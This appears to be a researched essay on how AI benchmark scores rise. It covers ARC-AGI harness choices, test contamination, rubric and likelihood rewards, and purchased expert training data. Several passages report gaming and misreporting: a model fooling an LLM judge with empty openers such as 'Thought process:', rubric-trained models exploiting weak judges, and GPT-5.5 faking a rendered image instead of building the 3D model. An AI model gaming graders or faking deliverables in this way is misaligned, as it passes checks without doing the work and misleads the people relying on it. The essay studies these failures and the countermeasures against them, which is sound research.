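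LMArena objected that the 500 questions, known as ArenaHard, are a fixed test without human voters, so the result can't show how much a model's rating on the site would rise. The comparison with MMLU is also a little unfair, since there is no obvious reason that practice at conversation would improve a model's knowledge. Scores on conversations from another website would better show how far the gain spread. Still, this is one of the few experiments that directly measure the effect of training on data that resembles the test, and the effect was large.

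Developers can also choose which of several results to publish. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed several scores in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra within hours. Astra's listed hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a mathematics test went from 87.8% to 78%, then up to 83%, and a later version of the page lists 87.8% again. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact model and setup, and some of its changes favored Anthropic. Whatever the motive, the swing in Fable's score was larger than many of the differences companies advertise.

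### ARC-AGI, a test built to resist targeting

The ARC-AGI tests are designed to make preparation useless. Their puzzles require little background knowledge, and the nonprofit ARC Prize keeps some of them unpublished. In the first two versions, the solver infers a rule from a few examples of colored grids. The third, which ARC Prize announced in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to discover the controls and the goal, and the score depends on how few actions the player takes compared with people.

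Models mastered the early versions anyway. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's contest, concluded that reasoning models' results still depended on how well their knowledge covered the tasks, and warned of "new forms of benchmark contamination". Keeping the answers secret prevents a model from memorizing them, but a developer can still generate any number of similar puzzles to train on.

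Scores fell sharply when the benchmark format changed, but recovered within months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |

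Astra has two scores because ARC Prize ran it with two *harnesses*, the software that controls what a model sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had objected that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of long games. When the harness kept the reasoning and summarized long games instead of cutting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

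ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same two settings raised Astra's best score on unpublished games from 62.7% to 99.9%, and the better run also cost less. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% using OpenAI's settings.

These settings differ from a harness written for the test. According to the website Noqta, an older Claude model using a harness tuned to particular public games scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. The benchmark's creator, François Chollet, accepts general settings that any customer can turn on but rules out software made to solve the benchmark. OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products, so they are arguably the better guide to what customers get.

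The comparison that spread after the launch was misleading. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, it set Astra's 99.9%, from a different harness, against Sol's 7.8% from the standard one. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement of 55 points, and the choice of harness can't explain it.

The gain could still reflect practice on similar games, since OpenAI hasn't published what it trained Astra on. Astra scored 61.2 on a broad index of benchmarks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 60.9 for Sol, which suggests the gain is narrow. But Astra also improved greatly on some unrelated tests of long tasks, such as Terminal-Bench Science, where it scored 64.6%, up from Sol's 22.4%. Being better at keeping track of a long task would help with both that test and the games.

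ARC Prize considered the result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization". Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, which much of the real world lacks.

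### FrontierMath and problems without answers

Mathematics offers a check that developers can't prepare for by collecting answers. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult problems, up from 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves almost no room to improve. Nobody could tell from the score alone whether Astra had become an excellent mathematician or had practiced extensively on problems of this type.

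However, the same models solved problems whose answers nobody knew. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between prime numbers had been that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. Astra also proved a better bound on unusually large gaps, improving a term that had not changed for over 80 years.

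Memorized answers can't explain these results. Practice on similar problems may well have contributed, but if practice enables a model to prove new theorems, it has produced real mathematical ability. So much of the rise in scores must be genuine, at least in mathematics. We can't tell from the discoveries how many of Astra's 97.6 points it would have earned without any targeting, because they are successes from a different and much less uniform set of problems.

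Computer security has a similar check, since a model can't have memorized an attack on a flaw that nobody has reported. During the test on recent flaws, Astra found and exploited two that were previously unknown. Chatbot Arena has no equivalent, because its ratings measure only voters' preferences.

### How large the effect is

In experiments where researchers leaked or rewrote a test, scores usually shifted by between a few points and about 20. That is enough to make rankings of closely matched models unreliable, but much less than Astra's 55-point gain on ARC-AGI-3. Nearly all of these measurements come from small or openly available models. The largest model in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), for instance, had 344 million weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model. The paper found that even one copy of a test in the pretraining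 data can greatly help a model, and that further training on fresh text dilutes the benefit.

No outsider has measured how much look-alike training contributes to the scores of the leading closed models. That would require comparing two versions of the same model, one of them trained without tasks resembling the benchmark, and only the developer could make them. Cohere's small model more than doubled its win rate with such training, so look-alike training could raise scores by more than the effects found for leaked questions.

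Developers also disclose little that would help outsiders estimate how much of a rising score comes from aiming at the benchmark. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes five kinds of contamination and argues that a private test set prevents only one of them. None of the documents it reviewed addressed all five, and only 13% stated how much effort had gone into getting the best performance out of the model. That percentage is approximate because the reviewers often disagreed about how to apply the categories.

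## Can unchecked work be given a checkable score?

Medical advice and legal memos have no answer key, so developers who want to train models on such work must score it some other way. They can grade an answer against a checklist, measure how close it comes to a known good one, or ask a model which of two answers is better. If these substitutes worked as well as a unit test, a developer could build a verifier for any task it cared enough about. The view that verifiers determine where models excel would then be the same as the view that developers' choices do.

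In January 2025, DeepSeek considered written proofs too hard to grade, but before the end of that year it was training on proofs that another model had graded. Proofs are a relatively easy case, though, because mathematicians agree on what makes one valid.

### Grading by rubric

For work with less agreement, the best-known method comes from Scale AI, which supplies training data. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one small Qwen model on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions.

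1. A strong model reads a question and a good reference answer, then writes a rubric for that question alone.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, decides which criteria each answer meets.
4. The weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward, and GRPO reinforces the answers that beat their group's average.

If criterion *j* has weight *w*ⱼ, and *c*ⱼ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

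Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ.

A rubric with a single criterion that a program can check is ordinary RLVR.

One of the medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. In the reference answer, a full correction is 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended dose is only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. Suppose a model correctly calculates 780 and then recommends giving all of it.

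| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the standard formula | 1.0 (essential) | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 over the first four hours | 1.0 (essential) | No |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 (important) | No |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 0.7 (important) | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 (important) | Yes |
| Recognizes the acidosis as severe | 0.3 (optional) | Yes |
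| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 (pitfall) | No |

The answer recommends five times the right dose but still earns 2.0 of 5.3 points, a reward of 0.38. GRPO compares each answer only with others in the same group, so if the group's average reward was 0.25, training would make this answer more likely.

Even so, Gunjal and colleagues found that training with rubrics worked better than training with a judge that just rated each answer from 1 to 10. The best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for which physicians wrote the grading criteria. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, the advantage was up to 7%. In the version that did best, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, so no weights were added up.

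A smaller experiment on HealthBench shows where the gain comes from. A model trained with the plain 1-to-10 judge scored 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge saw a reference answer, and to 32.0% when it used a rubric that a model had written without one. A rubric based on a reference answer led to 35.9%, slightly more than the physicians' own rubrics (34.8%). Labs pay experts to write rubrics, but in this case a model wrote them about as well when it had a good answer to work from.

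GPT-4o-mini graded the model's answers both in training and on the final HealthBench test, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from the model learning what that particular grader scores highly. This can't explain the gain on GPQA, which is multiple-choice, but that gain is much smaller.

Rubrics also help with tasks that a model almost never gets completely right. On the 75 tasks in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every criterion only 40.4% of the time, and five models did so less than 5% of the time. Those five would learn very little from an all-or-nothing reward, but they can learn from partial credit for the criteria they meet.

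### Rewarding closeness to a known good answer

A developer with a reference answer can skip the judge. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the model reasons about a question and answers it. The system then replaces the model's answer with the reference answer and looks up the probability the model gives to each token of the reference. These probabilities should be high if the reasoning was heading toward the right answer.

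The reward is the average of the token probabilities. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) had earlier used their product, which is the probability of the whole answer. Suppose a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and slightly different reasoning raises the first to 0.05. The product grows fivefold, although the model may only have become slightly more likely to use a synonym. The average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55.

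The newer method also subtracts the average the model would give the reference without reasoning, so that easy answers don't automatically earn a reward. If the average is 0.55 with reasoning and 0.40 without, the reward is 0.15. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) describes a close variant that leaves the model's own answer in place and measures how likely the model is to produce the reference after it.

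These methods work well for short answers, but the evidence for long ones is discouraging. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared several such rewards at Meta. On mathematics problems with short answers, the rewards matched right-or-wrong rewards or did slightly better. On written proofs and general requests, the model learned nothing from rewards based on the probability of the whole answer.

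If a model gives each token of a 300-token answer a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻²⁹. Raising every token to 0.81 is real progress, but the probability is still practically zero. Its natural logarithm rises from about −67 to −63, so a reward based on the logarithm reflects the improvement. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that this reward worked on long answers, but only about as well as training the model to imitate the reference answers directly. The model also nearly stopped reasoning before it answered. Developers could already use imitation on unchecked work, so this method added little for long answers.

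Scoring work against a reference answer also rewards resemblance to that answer. Two excellent legal memos on the same case may share few sentences, and a model that found a better argument than the one in the reference would get little credit for it.

### Kimi K2 as its own judge

*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on a predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, describes training with a judge that needs no reference answer. K2 writes several answers to a request, then acts as the judge, comparing them two at a time and ranking them. Comparing a pair is often easier than giving each answer a number, and this kind of training only requires knowing which answers in a group are better.

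The critic uses three sets of criteria. One covers general virtues such as clarity and natural conversation. Another counters known tricks by barring answers from opening with praise for the question or explaining why they are good answers. Moonshot's staff wrote the third set for particular kinds of request. Moonshot also cut off and penalized answers that exceeded a length limit.

A critic like this could drift, since nobody outside the loop corrects it. To prevent this, Moonshot kept training the critic on answers to checkable tasks, where a program can check which answer is right. The hope is that learning to recognize sound mathematics also makes the critic better at recognizing sound advice, so the method depends on transfer.

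K2 did well on open-ended work. It won 85.0% of its comparisons on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, which a language model judges, and in July 2025 it ranked fifth on LMArena's leaderboard, where people vote. But Moonshot didn't report results for a version of K2 trained without the self-critic, so we can't tell how much it contributed. Moonshot also acknowledges that K2 may sound more certain than it should, because the rules penalize phrases such as "I might be wrong".

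More recently, *Open Rubric System* (2026) has taken pairwise judging further by adapting the criteria to the two answers under comparison.

### How training finds a judge's weaknesses

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Judges tend to favor long answers, flattery and answers that claim to be good. According to *Reward Engine* (2026), they are also sensitive to presentation and to the order of the answers. A small bias does little harm when a judge grades a fixed set of answers once. But in training, the model tries a huge number of answers and learns to repeat whatever scores well, so its score can rise through the bias while the true quality stays the same or falls.

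*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a crude failure discovered by accident while training a model with an LLM judge. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, only had to decide whether each answer matched a reference. Partway through training, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had learned to write only an opener such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking these answers as correct.

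Zhao and colleagues then tried ten empty answers on other judges. On one set of general questions, Llama3-70B accepted a single comma as correct 79.7% of the time. GPT-4o accepted "Thought process:" 28.9% of the time, while the highest rates were 3.4% for OpenAI's o1 and 4.1% for Claude 4. Larger judges often accepted empty answers more frequently than mid-sized ones. Having the judge reason first, or taking a majority vote, didn't reliably help.

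Subtler failures grow as training continues. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), again at Scale AI and with Gunjal on the team, returned to rubrics for medicine and science in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained some models with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models not used in training checked the judges' verdicts.

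At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. So by the end, the model hadn't met most of the criteria newly credited to it. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain.

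Many of the errors were simple. In about a third of cases, a criterion had two requirements and the judge gave credit when the answer met only one. In the bicarbonate example, that would mean giving full credit for the right dose without the four-hour period. In other cases, the judge treated something the answer only implied as if it were stated, or accepted an answer that was merely on the right topic.

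### What countermeasures achieve

Training a judge to recognize empty answers works well. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting 7-billion-weight judge accepted none of the ten empty answers on the general questions, but on a second set of questions it accepted a lone colon 2.9% of the time. Its other verdicts didn't get worse, and it agreed closely with people.

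A better judge also helps against subtler hacking. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share of new credits that the panel rejected stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. That looks more like ordinary grading error than a model learning to exploit its judge. The HealthBench score kept improving until the end of training. However, GPT-OSS-120B costs much more to run, and developers often choose weak judges because they are cheap.

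A developer with only a weak judge can still stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how differently their model writes when it can and can't see the rubric. The difference shrinks while training is going well, and once it stops shrinking, further training is probably wasted or harmful. In every run, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the best checkpoint, and measuring it required no outside judge.

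Other methods work on the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at every step, so the checklist varies during training. *Reward Engine* tests the scoring against counterexamples before using it, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria beforehand.

Rubric repair matters because even a very accurate judge can't penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. In the medical run with the stronger judge, when grading with the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the *untrained* model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about 1.1 points for completeness and lost 0.9 for factual accuracy, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

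The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could be bloated, misleading or wrong. The model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues haven't tested this explanation by changing the rubrics, but it would fit an odd result from Gunjal and colleagues, in which removing all the pitfall criteria made no difference to the HealthBench score. HealthBench's own criteria also mostly reward content, so the 31% gain may hide some of the same damage.

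The panel is also made up of language models, which could share a bias toward short answers. Their ratings on individual criteria agreed with those of medical and scientific experts about as well as such experts agree with one another, but that doesn't show that people would prefer the same answers overall.

### How close the gains come to RLVR

A few studies have trained the same model with ordinary RLVR and with one of the substitutes. The substitutes compared this way include the reference-answer method and a rubric method from Huawei, which *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested on questions about images. The rubric method checks criteria exactly where possible and leaves the rest to a judge. For example, if an answer should give a certain time, a model extracts the time from the answer without seeing the correct one, and a program compares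 the two. An answer that clearly fails an essential criterion gets no reward, so the answer with the 780-unit dose would score 0 instead of 0.38.

| Study | Model and training data | Before | RLVR | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Ji and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9 | 52.6 | 53.6 |
| Yu, Ji and colleagues | Llama3.1-8B | 35.6 | 38.5 | 42.3 |
| Yu, Ji and colleagues | Gemma2-2B | 19.9 | 25.3 | 26.0 |
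| Yu, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-30B, ViRL | about 73.5 | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| Yu, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-30B, OpenMMR | about 73.5 | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| Yu, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-30B, DeepVision | about 73.5 | 77.4 | 78.2 |

(The scores are averages over seven benchmarks in the first study and fifteen in the second.)

The substitutes did at least as well as RLVR every time. But RLVR needs an answer key, so studies can make this comparison only on questions that have one. Simple rules often reject a correct answer because of its wording, and they check only the final answer, so a more flexible score could do better. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, concludes that rubrics complement exact checks and describes a study in which a mixture of the two beat either alone.

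Where no answer key exists, the closest available comparison is between training on a score and training by imitation, and the results conflict. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that scoring had no advantage over imitation on long answers. In the smaller HealthBench experiment, a model trained with rubrics scored 35.9% and one trained to imitate expert answers scored 20.4%, but the same judge produced the training rewards and graded the test.

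Verifiability seems to be largely a matter of effort when the quality of work consists of parts that someone can list and a strong judge can recognize. Effort may not be enough when quality depends on the work as a whole. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.3 points to about 1 in medicine and from 1.7 to 0.3 in science, but didn't produce a gain in either field.

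### A novel or a mission to Mars

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expressed some doubt about such work to Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a podcast interview that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), a reporter at Fortune, dates to February. Amodei was about 90% confident that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" concerned tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He was still "almost certain" that there was a reliable path to all of them.

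*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast with Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, replies that more work is checkable than it seems, because people can split a task into parts and check those. Rubrics rely on the same reasoning, and it is partly right. Engineers can simulate a spacecraft's trajectory and add up its supplies, and a program could catch a character whose eyes change color between chapters. But the medical models gave worse answers even though they met more of the listed criteria, and a novel can fail in far more unlisted ways than a medical answer can.

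Amodei's own confidence rested on gains from checkable tasks carrying over to tasks that can't be checked. When Patel suggested that his emphasis on verification showed a lack of faith in generalization, Amodei replied that Anthropic already saw substantial carryover, though he gave no figures. In the bad outcome he described, models learn to do every checkable task, but only some of that ability carries over to other work.

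## What purchased expert data and training environments do for professional work

A lab that doubts whether skill at mathematics will carry over to banking or tax can pay bankers and accountants to help train its model. Companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Mechanize have built businesses on meeting this demand. If commercial priorities shape what models do well, the effect should be easiest to see in these professions, because labs choose them based on what customers will pay.

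### What labs buy

The simplest product labs buy is a worked example, such as a contract that a lawyer drafted for the model to imitate. They also pay experts to grade or rank a model's answers and to write rubrics that a model can use for grading. The newest product is the training environment. Barber and Denain describe replicas of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal that traders use, each with tasks and a scorer. A single replica may hold hundreds of tasks.

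Here is how a supplier might build one for a bank, with hypothetical numbers.

1. A former banker writes the brief. A fund is buying a company for $500 million, using $200 million of its own money and borrowing the rest. The model gets the company's accounts and the loan terms. It must build a spreadsheet showing the fund's annual return if it sells after five years for eight times yearly earnings.
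2. The banker solves the task. Earnings reach $80 million, so the sale brings in $640 million. Repaying the remaining $140 million of debt leaves $500 million, or 2.5 times what the fund put in. That is a return of 20.1% a year.
3. An engineer loads the files into a replica of Excel and writes the scorer. It reads the return from the spreadsheet, then changes the sale price to seven times earnings and recalculates. The right answer is now 16.0%. If the model typed 20.1% into the cell instead of a formula, the number won't change.
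4. A second banker tries the task without seeing the solution, to confirm that it is possible. The supplier also has a model attempt it many times, to check that it succeeds sometimes but not always.
5. During training, the model makes dozens of attempts. Suppose the return is worth 0.4 points, the recalculation 0.4, and a rubric for layout and explanation 0.2. An attempt that forgets the debt arrives at 26.2% and earns at most 0.2. A typed-in answer earns at most 0.6, and a working spreadsheet can earn the full point.

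The recalculation in step 3 guards against reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered preventing reward hacking the most important thing to get right, and one founder said it takes many rounds of revision. Another interviewee complained that many website replicas are too buggy to be useful.

Experts are most useful for noticing what a good answer should include that nobody asked for. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, gives the example of Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that she could exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax on either date. But it didn't mention that she would lose this exclusion if the sale was delayed past about the end of August 2027. A scorer that checked only whether the agent answered Anna's question correctly would give it full marks.

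### Prices and budgets

Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A basic website replica costs about $20,000, but a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack can cost around $300,000, which would add $1,000 per task if spread over 300 tasks. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared license. Mechanize estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing to train a model on each task, so a badly made task can waste more money than it cost to buy.

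The labs don't disclose their budgets. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, enough to pay for 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, the venture capital firm Wing estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, and expected that to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even a fivefold increase from $90 million would reach only $450 million. Wing's estimate covers fewer kinds of supplier, which may explain part of the difference, and Anthropic may not have spent everything it discussed.

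Wing found OpenAI's total harder to isolate, but the company's interest in finance is clearer. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models.

The suppliers' revenue gives a better idea of the market's size. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of this, or roughly $560 million, came from AI model developers. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the lawyers, doctors and other contractors who do the work.

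In July, Mercor also bought Deeptune, which designs training environments and counted Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, among its backers, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Foody announced in November that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value in October 2025 (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Scale AI, an older supplier, had revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, before Meta absorbed most of the company.

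These are large sums, but labs spend far more on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. A data budget of $1 billion would be about 5% of that.

### Four tests of paid work

OpenAI built GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to test models on the kind of work that people are paid to do. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output, then chose the 44 mostly digital occupations in them with the largest total wages, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

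For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. When GDPval launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These figures overstate how well a model would do in an office, because GDPval supplies all the context and asks for a single response. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they received less context.

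More recent announcements often cite GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which a language model compares the outputs. Its ratings work like chess ratings, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a 2026 newsletter item, reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 1861, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5. The ratings compare models only with one another, so they can't show how either model would do against a professional.

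APEX-Agents, one of Mercor's own APEX tests, covers investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, with tasks that take a professional several hours in office software. When Mercor launched it in January 2026, the top score was 24%. By late September, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had reached 75.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Mercor revised the test in between, so some of the increase may come from the changes. On a separate test of accounting, the best score was 61.8%.

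The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale, uses real freelance projects such as designing jewelry, animating an advertisement or drawing floor plans. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result rose from 2.5% of projects to 15.8%, which Fable 5 achieved in mid-2026. (The figure was 16.1% when Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* first reported it.)

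One project shows why the human evaluators matter. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model and then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to catch this. The Center for AI Safety also tried an automated judge that it had calibrated on older models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. A lab that used such a judge as a reward could end up training its model to fake pictures. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help track relative progress.

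SemiAnalysis launched the newest of these tests, GDPx, in November 2026. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that AI revenue will come mainly from a few fields where better models are worth a high price, so a test should focus on those. They chose 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and software engineering, and left out government, real estate and insurance. *GDPx* lists the 14 specialist companies that helped build its 206 tasks.

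When GDPx launched, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12.0%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 16.4%. These scores are low partly because the builders wanted tasks that the best models could rarely solve, so a model that scores 12% can still be useful to a chip designer.

| Test | Who built it | Do the builders sell training data? | Best score at launch | Later score |
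|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | OpenAI | No, but OpenAI sells models | 47.6% | 83.0% (March 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Mercor | Yes | 24% | 75.5% (September 2026, revised test) |
| Remote Labor Index | Center for AI Safety and Scale | Scale does | 2.5% | 15.8% (mid-2026) |
| GDPx | SemiAnalysis and 14 partners | The partners do | 12.0% | 19.3% (November 2026) |

A data supplier can gain from almost any result on its own test, because low scores give labs a reason to buy data and rising scores suggest that the data works. Foody writes that Mercor's work for labs and for other businesses draws on "the same expert network, evaluation methods, and post-training infrastructure". If the bankers who write training tasks also write the test, or follow the same conventions as those who do, a model can learn what those bankers look for without seeing a test question. It would then improve more on APEX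 than in work at an actual bank. The Remote Labor Index is less open to this problem, since its projects and reference work come from real commissions.

### Did the purchases cause the gains?

Models improved rapidly on all four tests during a period of heavy spending on expert data, but they were also getting larger and better at reasoning and using tools. To isolate the effect of the data, a lab would have to train the same model with and without it, and the labs have published no such comparison for any profession.

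The best direct evidence comes from smaller experiments. Gunjal and colleagues improved a small model's medical answers by training it with medical rubrics, so this kind of data can improve performance within its own field. Their result doesn't show whether the model would also have become better at law. Cheng and colleagues did test transfer between fields, and their model needed training on questions about tables to get much better at them. This suggests that spreadsheet environments could be useful, but the tasks were short problems that a program could check, not work that a client would pay for.

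Models can also improve at professional work without new training. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work and to look at its files as images before submitting them. The prompt contained no expertise in any of the 44 occupations. With it, the share of attempts in which the model inspected its files rose from 15% to 97%. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

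Part of the Remote Labor Index's increase has a similar explanation. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models better software for controlling a computer and added a second agent that criticizes each piece of work until the first agent fixes it. It also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because Fable costs more to run. The center says these changes improve results, but it hasn't published how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% they account for.

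Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by late July. Two months later, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 led Mercor's APEX-1 test of banking, law, consulting and medicine with 75.6%, and Muse Spark 1.3 was second with 74.0%. So a lab didn't need to keep buying from Mercor to do well on Mercor's test. But Meta could still have been using data it bought earlier, and it had absorbed most of Scale, so this is better evidence about the value of one supplier than about the value of expert data in general.

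Early results from GDPx suggest broad progress. Between the launch and November 26, OpenAI's best score doubled, from 9.6% for GPT-6 Astra to 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Fable's rose from 8.5% to 16.4%. The new models came out within weeks of the test, too soon for either lab to have done much training specifically for GDPx. But the labs may well have bought similar tasks from the same partners earlier.

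Labs have bought expert work in finance and law, yet at launch nearly every model scored exactly zero on both parts of GDPx. This was partly because the tasks were all-or-nothing, so getting most of a financial model right got the same score as doing nothing. Kan and colleagues later switched to partial credit in one version of their ranking to learn more from these tasks. But partial credit can be too generous, as Hong and colleagues found when they tested models on Epoch AI's own work. The zeros are therefore compatible with the 75.5% score on APEX. Models can now do much of what a junior banker does, but they rarely finish the hardest assignments without a serious mistake.

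GDPx contains some evidence that developers' choices matter. Models from the same company sometimes have similar strengths and weaknesses, as one would expect if each company kept investing in the same fields, though shared pretraining data could produce the same pattern. Safety policy also affects the scores. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuse some tasks in biology and computer security, or have filters that block such tasks, and Kan and colleagues think this is probably why Google's models did best in biology. If so, the other companies' models scored lower because of deliberate restrictions rather than the difficulty of the tasks or a shortage of data.

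### Professions that get little attention

Comparing professions for which labs buy a lot of expert data with similar ones for which they buy little would help separate the effect of spending from general progress. Nobody outside the labs knows how much they spend on each profession, but benchmark coverage gives some idea of where they focus.

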